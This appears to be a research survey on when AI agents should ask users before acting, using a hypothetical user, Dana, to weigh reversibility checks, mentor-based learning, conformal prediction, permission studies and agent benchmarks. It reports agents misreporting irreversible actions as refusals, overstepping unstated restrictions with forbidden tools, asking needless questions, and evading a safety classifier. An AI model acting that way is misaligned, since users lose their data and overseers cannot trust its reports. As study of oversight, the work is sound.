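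Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a check that looks for a way to undo each action before an agent takes it. A person first writes down what would reverse each of the agent's tools and how complete the reversal would be. An exact reversal scores up to 1, and an action with no reversal scores 0. If undoing an action leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, the score falls by a weight that the same person set for that kind of loss. A plan to undo several steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses anything below 0.80. With full confidence in the tool's entry, a fee with a weight of 0.1 scores 0.9 and passes, while a weight of 0.3 scores 0.7 and fails. The person who sets the weight therefore decides how much customers mind the fee.

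Kang and colleagues tested the check with six models on simulated customer-service tasks. It raised the average task score of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but overall it helped in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and task type. It often made results worse in retail and for the stronger models. The scores don't directly measure how much harm the check prevented. The system can also ask the user to confirm an action it can't undo, but the researchers compared only the version that refuses, so the results don't show how well the same labels would work for deciding when to ask.

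A label on a tool can also be wrong for a particular case. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Cancelling does little harm if there is a seat on the later flight and may do a lot if there isn't, so the agent should check before it cancels anything. The agent has to predict the harm in each new case, but here the prediction depends on seat availability rather than the traveller's values. The agent needs to know how much the window matters only if the last seat is on the aisle. Current agents often fail at a more basic level. The best of 17 models scored 59.5% on the benchmark's main measure, and some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

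Even when an action is reversible, someone has to reverse it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with an unresolved doubt may act without asking if it tells the user about the doubt in time to undo the action. They tested this with requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when the search listed one matching reservation but gave the count as two. When they told 13 agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to undo their changes, agents that had previously held back acted more often. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem at most half the times they acted.

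If Dana learns within the month that the backup in online storage is gone, she can get it back at a loss of only 2. Otherwise she loses 500. Given a 2% chance that she minds, the assistant should move the backup without asking only if the chance that she finds out in time is above 90%. She probably won't find out unless the assistant tells her.

Even an assistant that normally checks before irreversible actions may learn not to. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an assistant to delete a scheduled job and tells it not to ask for confirmation. The assistant saves a note that this user doesn't want to confirm destructive or irreversible actions. Later, on a different chore, the note leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 to cancel what looks like a duplicate appointment but is for the user's dependant, and is the last one before an enrolment deadline. The model made this mistake in all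 ten runs with the note and in none of the ten without it.

The assistant in that example had a value model and would have done better without it. A fixed rule requiring confirmation before any cancellation, which the assistant couldn't overwrite, would have saved the appointment.

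## Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A new nurse who sees a rash she doesn't recognise can fetch a doctor without knowing how dangerous it is or what the patient fears. An assistant could similarly ask when a case differs from its earlier cases, or when its predictions disagree. Measures of impact and reversibility depend on what an action would do, but these triggers depend on what the assistant doesn't know. The triggers also come with mathematical guarantees, which are the most serious challenge to the claim that asking well requires a value model.

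### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that faces a long series of situations in which a mistake may do irreparable harm. At each step it either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows it what they would do. The payoff for each step is the chance of avoiding such harm at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it at every step. The agent never sees the payoffs. If Dana were the mentor, she would answer "delete" or "keep" for each file the agent asked about, without giving reasons or saying how bad a mistake would be.

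Answers about some files have to carry over to others, or the assistant would need to ask about all six thousand. Plaut and colleagues assume a condition they call *local generalization*:

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the present situation, *x*′ is an earlier one, *m* gives the mentor's choice in each, and μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* does no irreparable harm in situation *x*. *L* is a fixed number. Under this condition, copying the mentor's choice from one situation to a similar one adds little risk.

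This condition isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In their proof, the situations fall into many small groups, and an answer about one group doesn't help the agent with the others, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but the risks add up. For example, if each of five thousand steps has a 0.1% risk, the chance of avoiding harm is less than 1%.

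The outlook improves if the mentor follows one of a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. (Learning theorists measure this by the set's VC or Littlestone dimension. With the first, the situations also mustn't be too concentrated.) The agent then works as follows:

1. It gives each possible policy a weight, which it lowers when the policy wrongly predicts the mentor's answer.
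2. It picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that policy recommends.
3. It finds the most similar case in which the mentor chose that action. If even that case is further away than a set threshold, it asks.
4. Otherwise it takes the action. It also asks at random now and then to keep the weights accurate.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits the harm each one can do.

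*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents whose actions affect which situations they face later. If one action leads to heaven forever and another to hell forever, an agent with no help can't tell which is which without trying one. Some earlier researchers judged an agent only by how well it did from wherever it ended up, so an agent in hell could get a perfect score. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start.

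If *T* is the number of steps and *n* the number of features that describe a situation, the guarantees grow or shrink with *T* as follows:

| Paper | Harm | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Added risk of catastrophe over all steps: *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) × log *T* | *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) × log *T* |
| 2025 | Total reward lost: *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × log *T* | *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) |

The table leaves out constant factors, including *L*, which multiplies the harm. As the number of steps grows, the added risk in the first row shrinks to zero. In the second row, the total loss may grow, but the average loss per step shrinks to zero. In both rows, the share of steps on which the agent asks also shrinks to zero.

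This challenges the argument. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, and nobody tells it what would be catastrophic. Given the same answers from the mentor, it asks the same questions whatever the payoffs are. The guarantee holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization.

The agent has a model of the mentor's values, since its weighted policies predict what the mentor would choose. It learns that model by asking, so asking is how it infers values rather than a substitute for inferring them. But its decision to ask depends mainly on how far the present case is from earlier ones, and it seems an assistant could measure that distance without knowing what Dana cares about.

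### What makes two files similar

Suppose Dana had copied one of her father's messages out of the backup as a 1.2-megabyte audio file. The disk also holds a cached podcast trailer of 1.3 megabytes in the same format, which she has told the assistant to delete. The distance between the two files, measured by size and format, is 0.1. Keeping the message would certainly avoid irreparable harm, and deleting it would certainly cause it, so the left side of the formula is 1 and *L* must be at least 10. If the files were the same size, the distance would be zero and no value of *L* would satisfy the condition.

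An assistant that measures similarity this way may well delete the message without asking, because it has already dealt with an almost identical file. If the measure also included whose voice is on the recording, the two files would be far apart. That would be an improvement only because Dana cares about her father's voice and not about the trailer. Adding a feature she doesn't care about, such as whether the file's name has an even number of letters, wouldn't help her.

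Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, they write, a better encoding of the images would treat the two as dissimilar. They add that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding, as long as it can find the distance to the nearest earlier case. But those distances still have to match differences in what would be catastrophic, so the measure of similarity already contains a judgment of what matters.

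Researchers who study fairness have faced this difficulty for years. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and others proposed that a fair system should treat similar people similarly. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018), the condition is

|*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *h* is a person's chance of a favourable decision and *d* is the distance between two people, which the paper assumes is known in advance. This has nearly the same form as local generalization. According to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), defining the distance would itself seem to require solving "a non-trivial problem in fairness". *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes similarity between people as an "essentially contested construct" that depends on context.

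*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposed learning an approximate distance by asking a human judge a limited number of questions. Dana's assistant could similarly ask whether her father's message belongs with the podcast trailer or with the family photographs. It would then be learning about her values in order to know when to ask about other files.

A designer could instead choose the features once for all users, which fits the middle reading. Or a language model could judge similarity, using what it has learned about people's values from human writing. The model would probably put a file called "Dad voicemail" near the family photographs, but the assistant would have to listen to a file called "audio_0417" before the model could place it correctly.

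Software that detects unfamiliar inputs doesn't avoid the problem either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a detector based on a classifier's uncertainty measures only uncertainty about which known label to use. A classifier trained to sort files into caches, documents and photographs might label the voice message a cache with high confidence, so the assistant wouldn't ask.

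*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. A detector can learn to separate them in some settings where there is a gap. Cached clips and family recordings overlap in size and format but not in what they mean to Dana. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that the choice of which images to count as unfamiliar affected test results more than the choice of detector did.

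### The price of asking more often

The designers could try to make this crude measure safe by lowering the threshold, so that answers carry over only to very similar files. The added risk from a single mistake is at most *L* times the threshold. If *L* is 10 and the designers accept a 1% risk, the threshold is 0.001 megabytes. The assistant then has to ask about any audio file whose size differs by more than a kilobyte from every audio file Dana has let it delete.

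The number of questions grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose that each feature runs from 0 to 1 and that one answer covers a tenth of the range. Ten answers cover one feature, 100 cover every combination of two, and 10ⁿ cover every combination of *n*. Halving the distance each answer covers raises these numbers to 20, 400 and 20ⁿ, so with *n* features it multiplies the number of questions by 2ⁿ. The bound on questions in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues has a term that grows in the same way.

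| Features | Cases multiplied by | If the assistant asked about 30 before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 8 | 240 |
| 6 | 64 | 1,920 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 30,720 |

With ten features, the assistant would have to ask about every file on the disk long before it reached the last figure.

The number of features also determines how quickly the agent can become independent. In the 2025 result, the guaranteed limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question is proportional to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). Halving that limit takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, meaning the limit on the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps. They suggest that giving the agent a set of earlier cases to learn from could help considerably.

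These are worst-case figures. Dana's four thousand cache files are much alike, so a few answers might cover them all. But if the measure includes only size and format, no threshold above zero will separate two files that match on both. The assistant would have to ask about both files, even if Dana had just answered a question about an identical-looking one.

Adding the missing feature solves this, but designers can't add every feature that might matter. Extra features did no lasting harm in the simulations by Milli and colleagues. Here, though, halving the threshold multiplies the number of questions, and each extra feature doubles that multiplier. To keep the number of questions manageable, somebody has to choose a few features that reflect what people care about.

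### Avoiding anything without a precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no measure of similarity. The agent starts with a vast collection of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it observes what happens. Before acting, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best expected reward under the least favourable of those models.

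The agent also has a set of guesses about how its mentor behaves. It draws one of these guesses and one model of the world at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate exceeds the value of the pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan is worthless in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

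Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose *E* is the deletion of a dead parent's voice. Provided that *E* isn't too complex to compute, the agent's collection includes a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until *E* happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before *E* can tell the two models apart. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering the twin, any plan that immediately causes *E* is worthless in the worst case, so the agent chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor. The probability that it ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

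(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the true model's initial probability and *c* is the twin's probability divided by the true model's. Nobody has to define *E* or tell the agent that it is bad.

This comes closest to refuting the argument, but the protection requires the agent to ask more often when *c* is small. Suppose the agent has watched the mentor long enough that *w* is almost 1, and *c* is one in a million. To keep the risk below 1%, 1 − β must be less than one in a hundred million. The agent then has to consider every model more probable than that, including any in which disaster follows the first deletion on a Thursday or the first deletion of a file whose name starts with "q". Almost every file on Dana's disk is the first of some kind, so the agent could have to hand over control very often before it had enough precedents.

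Designers could reduce these interruptions by lowering β and giving a higher *c* to events that people usually mind, such as losing family recordings. That would express a value judgment as a probability. The agent also learns from rewards, so someone would have to score its performance, whereas the agents in Plaut and colleagues' papers need only the mentor's answers. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to become independent, and they describe an ideal agent that no computer could run in a complex environment.

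### KnowNo and conformal prediction

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues applied a more practical method to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Someone might ask a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to suggest four actions, adds "an option not listed here", and has the model score its confidence in each option. These scores may be unreliable, so KnowNo corrects for their errors with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers.

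The researchers collected 400 such examples and recorded how far the model's confidence in each correct option fell short of 1. To allow a 15% error rate, the basic method takes the 341st smallest shortfall, since 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that shortfall is 0.8, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 0.2. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks for help otherwise.

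In new situations drawn from the same source, the correct option will remain at least 85% of the time on average. If the person always answers correctly, the robot succeeds at least that often. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off to be 99% confident that the guarantee held given the examples they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step in each task.

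In one experiment, a robot sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The robot knew only some of these preferences. It completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it couldn't ask. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. In a kitchen task, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with its usual language model and 86% with GPT-3.5, which was worse at choosing options. With both models, it met its target for including a correct option.

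This supports the reply that a rough value model is good enough for an assistant that can ask. With conformal prediction, a worse model leads to more questions rather than a higher error rate. But the examples have to show what people wanted. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples and four hours for longer tasks. They suggest a household robot could collect its examples from its owner, who would tell it what they intended.

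Dana could label 400 randomly chosen files in about 67 minutes at ten seconds each. Even if the assistant then made the right choice for 99% of her six thousand files, it would get 60 wrong. If only 20 files mattered deeply to her, all 20 could be among those 60. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the guarantee holds on average but not for every case or subgroup.

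*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) explains that a related method, *conformal risk control*, can limit the average loss instead of the number of errors. The recording could then count for 500 and an old train timetable for 1, but somebody has to supply those numbers.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports that KnowNo often asks when the instruction is clear, and that its own method does this less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to leave fewer options after calibration, and reports substantially fewer requests for help.

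Other papers examine the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration examples. This assumption would fail if Dana inherited her father's computer and copied its contents to her laptop. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), it can also fail when people use a system repeatedly and the system adapts. The paper recommends versions of conformal prediction designed for changing data. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends one of these to robots that receive an expert's feedback only occasionally.

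### Doubts about facts and doubts about wishes

The assistant can search Dana's online storage for other copies of the voice messages, but only Dana can say whether she would mind losing the last one. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates these two kinds of doubt. If plausible interpretations of the user's goal call for different actions, the agent should ask the user. If the goal is clear but the right action isn't, the agent should investigate. If neither doubt is serious, it should act.

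A single confidence score can confuse doubt about whether an action will work with doubt about what the principal wants. An assistant that is unsure whether a file will open might ask Dana when it could try opening it. It might also be certain that a file is an audio recording and not consider whether she wants it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore uses test tasks with separate labels for whether the goal was underspecified and whether the agent succeeded.

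A system that asks when several models disagree has the same difficulty. Five models' agreement that a file is audio doesn't show whether Dana would mind losing it. Models that predict whether she would mind are models of her values, and all five can make the same mistake. Ren and colleagues tested a version that gave a language model 20 differently worded prompts. In some situations none of the 20 answers was correct, so the system assigned the correct option a probability of zero.

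*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that asks when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. In the tests, a failed action could reveal that information was missing. Deleting Dana's backup would succeed without an error, so the assistant would need some other reason to suspect it had misunderstood her.

Even searching for facts requires some idea of what matters. Checking for other copies of all six thousand files could take a long time, and some files, such as a browser cache, don't need a second copy. The assistant has a reason to look for another copy of the voice messages only if it thinks Dana might mind losing the one on her laptop.

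## How well a person's wish to be asked can be predicted

If a good escalation policy requires predicting what Dana would mind, its success depends largely on how often those predictions are right. Some of the best evidence concerns permissions, such as whether an app may read someone's location or an assistant may share their bank details. People make these decisions so often that researchers can predict their answers and then check.

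### Phone users' decisions

Older Android phones asked people to accept all of an app's permissions at installation. Newer ones asked the first time an app requested a certain kind of data, then applied the same answer to its later requests. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tried to predict the user's decision on each request, so that the phone would ask only when the prediction was doubtful.

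Researchers put modified software on people's phones in early 2016 and analysed data from the 131 who used it for more than 20 days. Each person's apps requested sensitive data about once every six seconds, so nobody could have answered every request. Once a day, the phone picked a recent request and asked its owner whether they would have allowed it. In 4,224 answers, owners said they would have refused 60% of the requests.

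The best model used the kind of data requested, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on the screen, and how often the person had refused similar requests. Its success depended heavily on the person. About 53% of participants allowed or refused almost everything, while the rest varied their answers with circumstances such as whether they could see that the app was running.

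| Basis of the prediction | Everyone | People who varied their answers | People who rarely did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's first answer for each app and kind of data | 84.6% | 64.5% | 93.3% |
| Other people's answers only | 66.6% | 56.2% | 86.4% |
| Other people's answers and 12 of the person's own | 96.8% | about 80% | nearly 100% |

The figures are median accuracies, and the 80% comes from a reported 43% cut in errors. Given only other people's answers, the model did little better than a rule of always refusing. Adding twelve of the person's own answers raised the median by 30 points. But most of these people were easy to predict, so the median doesn't show how accurate the model was for the harder ones. For people who weighed the circumstances, it still got about one decision in five wrong.

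The model's accuracy also depended on which answers it was trained on. When Wijesekera and colleagues trained it on about 24 randomly chosen answers from each person, it got 7.6% of decisions wrong. When they instead used each person's answer to the first request of each new type, it needed an average of nine answers per person and got 3.2% wrong. Asking about unfamiliar cases was therefore an efficient way to learn what people wanted, even though unfamiliarity alone doesn't show what they care about.

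More questions didn't help with everyone. For ten participants, the model's predictions of some decisions were still uncertain after 12 answers. Its median accuracy was 60% for these participants and 98% for the others. The researchers couldn't tell whether the ten answered at random or for reasons the model didn't capture. They suggested asking such people fewer questions and accepting more mistakes.

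The study is weaker evidence about rare decisions, because the researchers deliberately asked most often about the most frequent requests. More than half of their questions concerned information about nearby Wi-Fi networks, and only about 0.5% concerned browser history. This made sense for reducing interruptions, but Dana will decide only once whether to delete her father's voice messages. Her answers about caches would also help a model predict that decision much less than one answer about Wi-Fi helps it predict the next. Participants also had nothing to lose by answering carelessly, since their answers didn't change what the apps could read.

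### Sharing data with an AI agent

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of decisions. They asked 205 Americans, recruited online, to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for purposes such as travel, shopping and tax. One question might be whether the assistant could give a tax program their social security number.

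The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, predict whether each person would allow or refuse a request. It received the person's age, education, attitudes to privacy and past decisions, along with suggestions based on people who had made similar choices. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. A system that acted only on those most confident predictions would have to ask about the other three quarters. In the same proportions, Dana's assistant would have to ask about more than 4,400 files.

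As with the phones, the model was more accurate when it had more information about the person's own choices. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no past decisions, 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks, and 85.1% with decisions from four to sixteen. Participants had allowed 69% of the requests in the data, so a rule that always predicted yes would have been slightly more accurate than the model with no past decisions. But that rule would have missed every refusal, while the model identified about seven in ten.

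With the full history, the model would still have shared data in 15% of the cases where the person had said never to. It was least accurate on data people disagreed about. It was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59% of the time about payment details, where it usually withheld data the person would have shared. One participant generally shared data about travel, health and their home but not about money, shopping or their social life. The model got only 49% of that person's decisions right, apparently because it applied what it had learned in one area to another.

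Suggestions based on similar people also caused some errors. They were correct 99.5% of the time for the fifth of users whom the model predicted best, and 89.5% of the time for the fifth it predicted worst. For the worst-predicted fifth, the model tended to follow the incorrect suggestions. Information about other people is least reliable for those who differ most from them, which may include Dana if few people keep a dead parent's voice in an old phone backup.

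People's answers are an imperfect guide to what they want. When the study presented unnecessary data as necessary for a task and participants believed this, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learns to predict those answers perfectly will share data people had no reason to give away.

### Saying yes and still wanting to be asked

A person can be certain to say yes to something and still want to be asked, like a boss who longs for a vacation but wants to decide when to take it. Wu and colleagues recorded this wish separately by letting participants answer "always share" or "never share", or answer yes or no and ask to be asked again next time.

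| Tool and purpose | Always share | Yes, but ask next time | No, but ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Music, entertainment | 68.3% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Calendar, work | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Banking, finance | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| Cloud storage, work | 22.6% | 64.5% | 7.3% | 5.6% |

Participants chose "always" for 34% of requests and "never" for 11%. They wanted to be asked again about the other 55%, most of which they had just allowed. But the researchers trained the prediction model only on the "always" and "never" answers. Its 85.1% accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts decisions that people were already willing to hand over, not how well a system can predict whether they want to hand them over.

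This is a problem for any assistant that asks only when it is unsure of the answer. Suppose it is 98% sure that Dana will let it open her cloud storage. If she is among the 64.5%, the assistant will get the permission right but fail to ask when she wanted to be asked. The formula for the value of asking can account for this if the assistant counts being left out of the decision as a loss to Dana, in addition to any bad outcome, but then it has to predict that loss too.

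Some of the people who wanted to be asked again may have valued control for its own sake, while others may have expected the next request to be different. A system that understood how the requests differed could ask the second group less often. The study doesn't separate these reasons. The researchers released their data, so someone could train a model on all four answers and measure how well it predicts the wish to be asked.

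That wish also changes with the assistant's behaviour. When Wu and colleagues included data the task didn't need, 79% of participants answered "never share" at least once. 68% did so on the questions without this mistake, though there were three times as many of those questions.

### Benchmarks that score an agent's questions

Permission studies show what people want, but not whether an AI agent asks at the right time while it works. Several 2026 benchmarks test this by removing information from a task and recording what the agent does.

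In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) left three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A database task might call for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those about a gap. In April 2026 the researchers published scores for four models, which are enough to calculate both kinds of error.

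| Model | Database tasks: gaps missed | Database tasks: needless questions | Programming tasks: gaps missed | Programming tasks: needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

The first figure in each pair is the share of gaps the agent never asked about, and the second is the share of its questions that didn't concern any gap. GPT-5.3-Codex asked few useful questions in either kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on databases, but on programming tasks it missed almost two thirds of the gaps, and nearly three quarters of its questions didn't concern any gap. An agent can therefore ask many unnecessary questions and still miss gaps in the same job.

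These errors greatly reduced task completion. The models completed 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but 5–39% when they had to decide what to ask.

The agents also had to find the gaps before they could ask about them. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but 11% when Trinh and colleagues didn't let it. However, each gap in the benchmark has a single correct answer that the agent needs to complete the task, whereas an agent could successfully delete Dana's backup without asking anything.

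*AgentAbstain*, from July 2026, comes closer to Dana's case. It pairs each task the agent should carry out with a nearly identical one where it should refuse or ask because of a contradiction, a missing detail or an unexpected risk. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and stopped correctly on 59.1% of the tasks where they should refuse or ask.

| Model | Didn't stop when it should have | Didn't act when it should have |
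|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 8.3% |
| Average of 17 models | 40.9% | 19.4% |

The last column includes agents that failed at the task as well as those that asked needless questions. Even so, the models clearly differ in which error they tend to make. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to stop far more often.

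In *AgentAbstain*, agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something than when it would only produce a bad report. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of the others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports similar results for agents given vague instructions for managing software and servers. In between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs, the agent crossed at least one boundary on what it should do, and signs that an action could cause wide damage barely made agents less likely to take it.

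Some benchmarks also include requests for approval. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps. In one task, an agent has to exchange a shirt and finds that the price has gone up. If the user has told it to check with them about a price increase, it only has to compare the two prices. Without that instruction, it has to judge how large an increase the user would want to hear about, which requires a small model of the user's values.

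The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of these tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% when it got information by asking the simulated user, and 78.1% when the researchers gave it the user's knowledge at the start. Some failures came from operating the apps, but much of the difficulty was in getting the right information from the user.

### Restrictions that nobody mentioned

Dana didn't tell her assistant to keep the voice messages, because she didn't think of them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a comparable position. They took 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder, and made versions in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran each version in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The models were two versions each of GPT-5.6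 and DeepSeek V4, plus GLM-5.3.

| What the agent learned about the restrictions | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it needed | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Something ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Nothing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the researchers removed the goal, agents often got stuck, which at least gave them a reason to ask. With the restrictions removed instead, agents finished the task as often as before. Every finished run broke a restriction, but a user who looked only at the result would see nothing wrong.

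When the agents weren't told the restrictions, only 4.7% of runs kept to them. This partly reflects how the researchers built the test, because they had made forbidden tools available, some of which opened protected information. But a new employee who found a program for opening other people's credentials might well check before using it, and the agents seldom did. Huang and colleagues estimated that if each agent that asked for clarification had received all the missing information, the share would have risen only to 9.4%.

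These results show how poorly agents chose when to ask, but not how well they could choose with better training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to help. They proposed training a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply helps in reaching the correct answer and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask, which improved both its questions and its results, even in the kind of task it hadn't trained on.

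Both kinds of training need someone to say which questions were worth asking. Researchers can define the missing number in advance for a pit stop, but for Dana's disk someone would have to ask Dana, or people enough like her, what they would have wanted to hear about. So the evidence that asking can be trained supports the idea that designers can build good escalation policies, but the training would give the system a value model rather than remove the need for one.

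### What happens when people use Claude Code

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy drew on real sessions, whereas benchmarks use simulated people. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. According to Darwin AI's summary of the study, 21% of Claude's stops were to gather diagnostic information and 13% were to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions).

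Those interruptions suggest that Claude missed a question, because the person had something useful to say that Claude hadn't asked for. But they can't reveal every missed question, because people don't interrupt actions they haven't noticed. Some people would also rather correct the agent now and then than answer its questions.

How often users want to be asked also changes as they gain experience. According to the summary by CFA UK, a professional body for investors, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, so an assistant that still relied on the preferences it learned in their first week would ask too often a few months later.

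### Claude Code's automatic approvals

Anthropic now uses a classifier to decide which of Claude Code's actions to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users could previously avoid constant permission prompts by confining the agent to an isolated part of the computer, but they had to configure each new ability. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the launch that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It allowed local file operations and blocked riskier actions, such as mass deletions. If it blocked too many actions, the system went back to asking the user.

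According to the blog gu-log (2026), the written rules include more than twenty default rules for actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, cross a "trust boundary", bypass review or affect other people. Users can change the rules, add exceptions and say which websites and storage services they trust, so they can correct Anthropic's general judgment about what people mind.

Some of these phrases need little interpretation. Once a user has listed the trusted websites, a program can check whether an address is on the list. "Destroy data" is harder to apply, because clearing a cache also destroys data and hardly anyone minds. The classifier should allow a mass deletion of four thousand cache files, which Dana would happily approve, but stop the deletion of the phone backup, which is a single local file. Counting files won't separate these cases, so the classifier has to predict which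 loss the user would care about.

According to Anthropic's published error rates, as gu-log reports them, adding a second stage to its classifier reduced false alarms but let more harmful actions through. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, compared with 1.8% for the first stage alone. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had been overeager.

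At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, Dana's six thousand steps would produce about 24 needless interruptions, which she could tolerate. The 17% miss rate is more worrying, and it matters most for consultation because it comes from real cases of an agent going too far. But it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

In one test, the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands, according to the software company Hyrax, while Anthropic's hired testers missed most of the same commands. The classifier also didn't get worse as the session went on. When almost anyone would object to an action, an accurate prediction can protect people better than asking them. This counts against treating consultation as the safe default, but the test didn't measure how well the classifier predicts objections that only Dana would have.

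People aren't always such poor judges. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, though they approve nearly all its permission prompts. This is probably because they read plans and click through prompts, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Dana might similarly catch the backup in a short plan for her disk, if the assistant judged it worth including.

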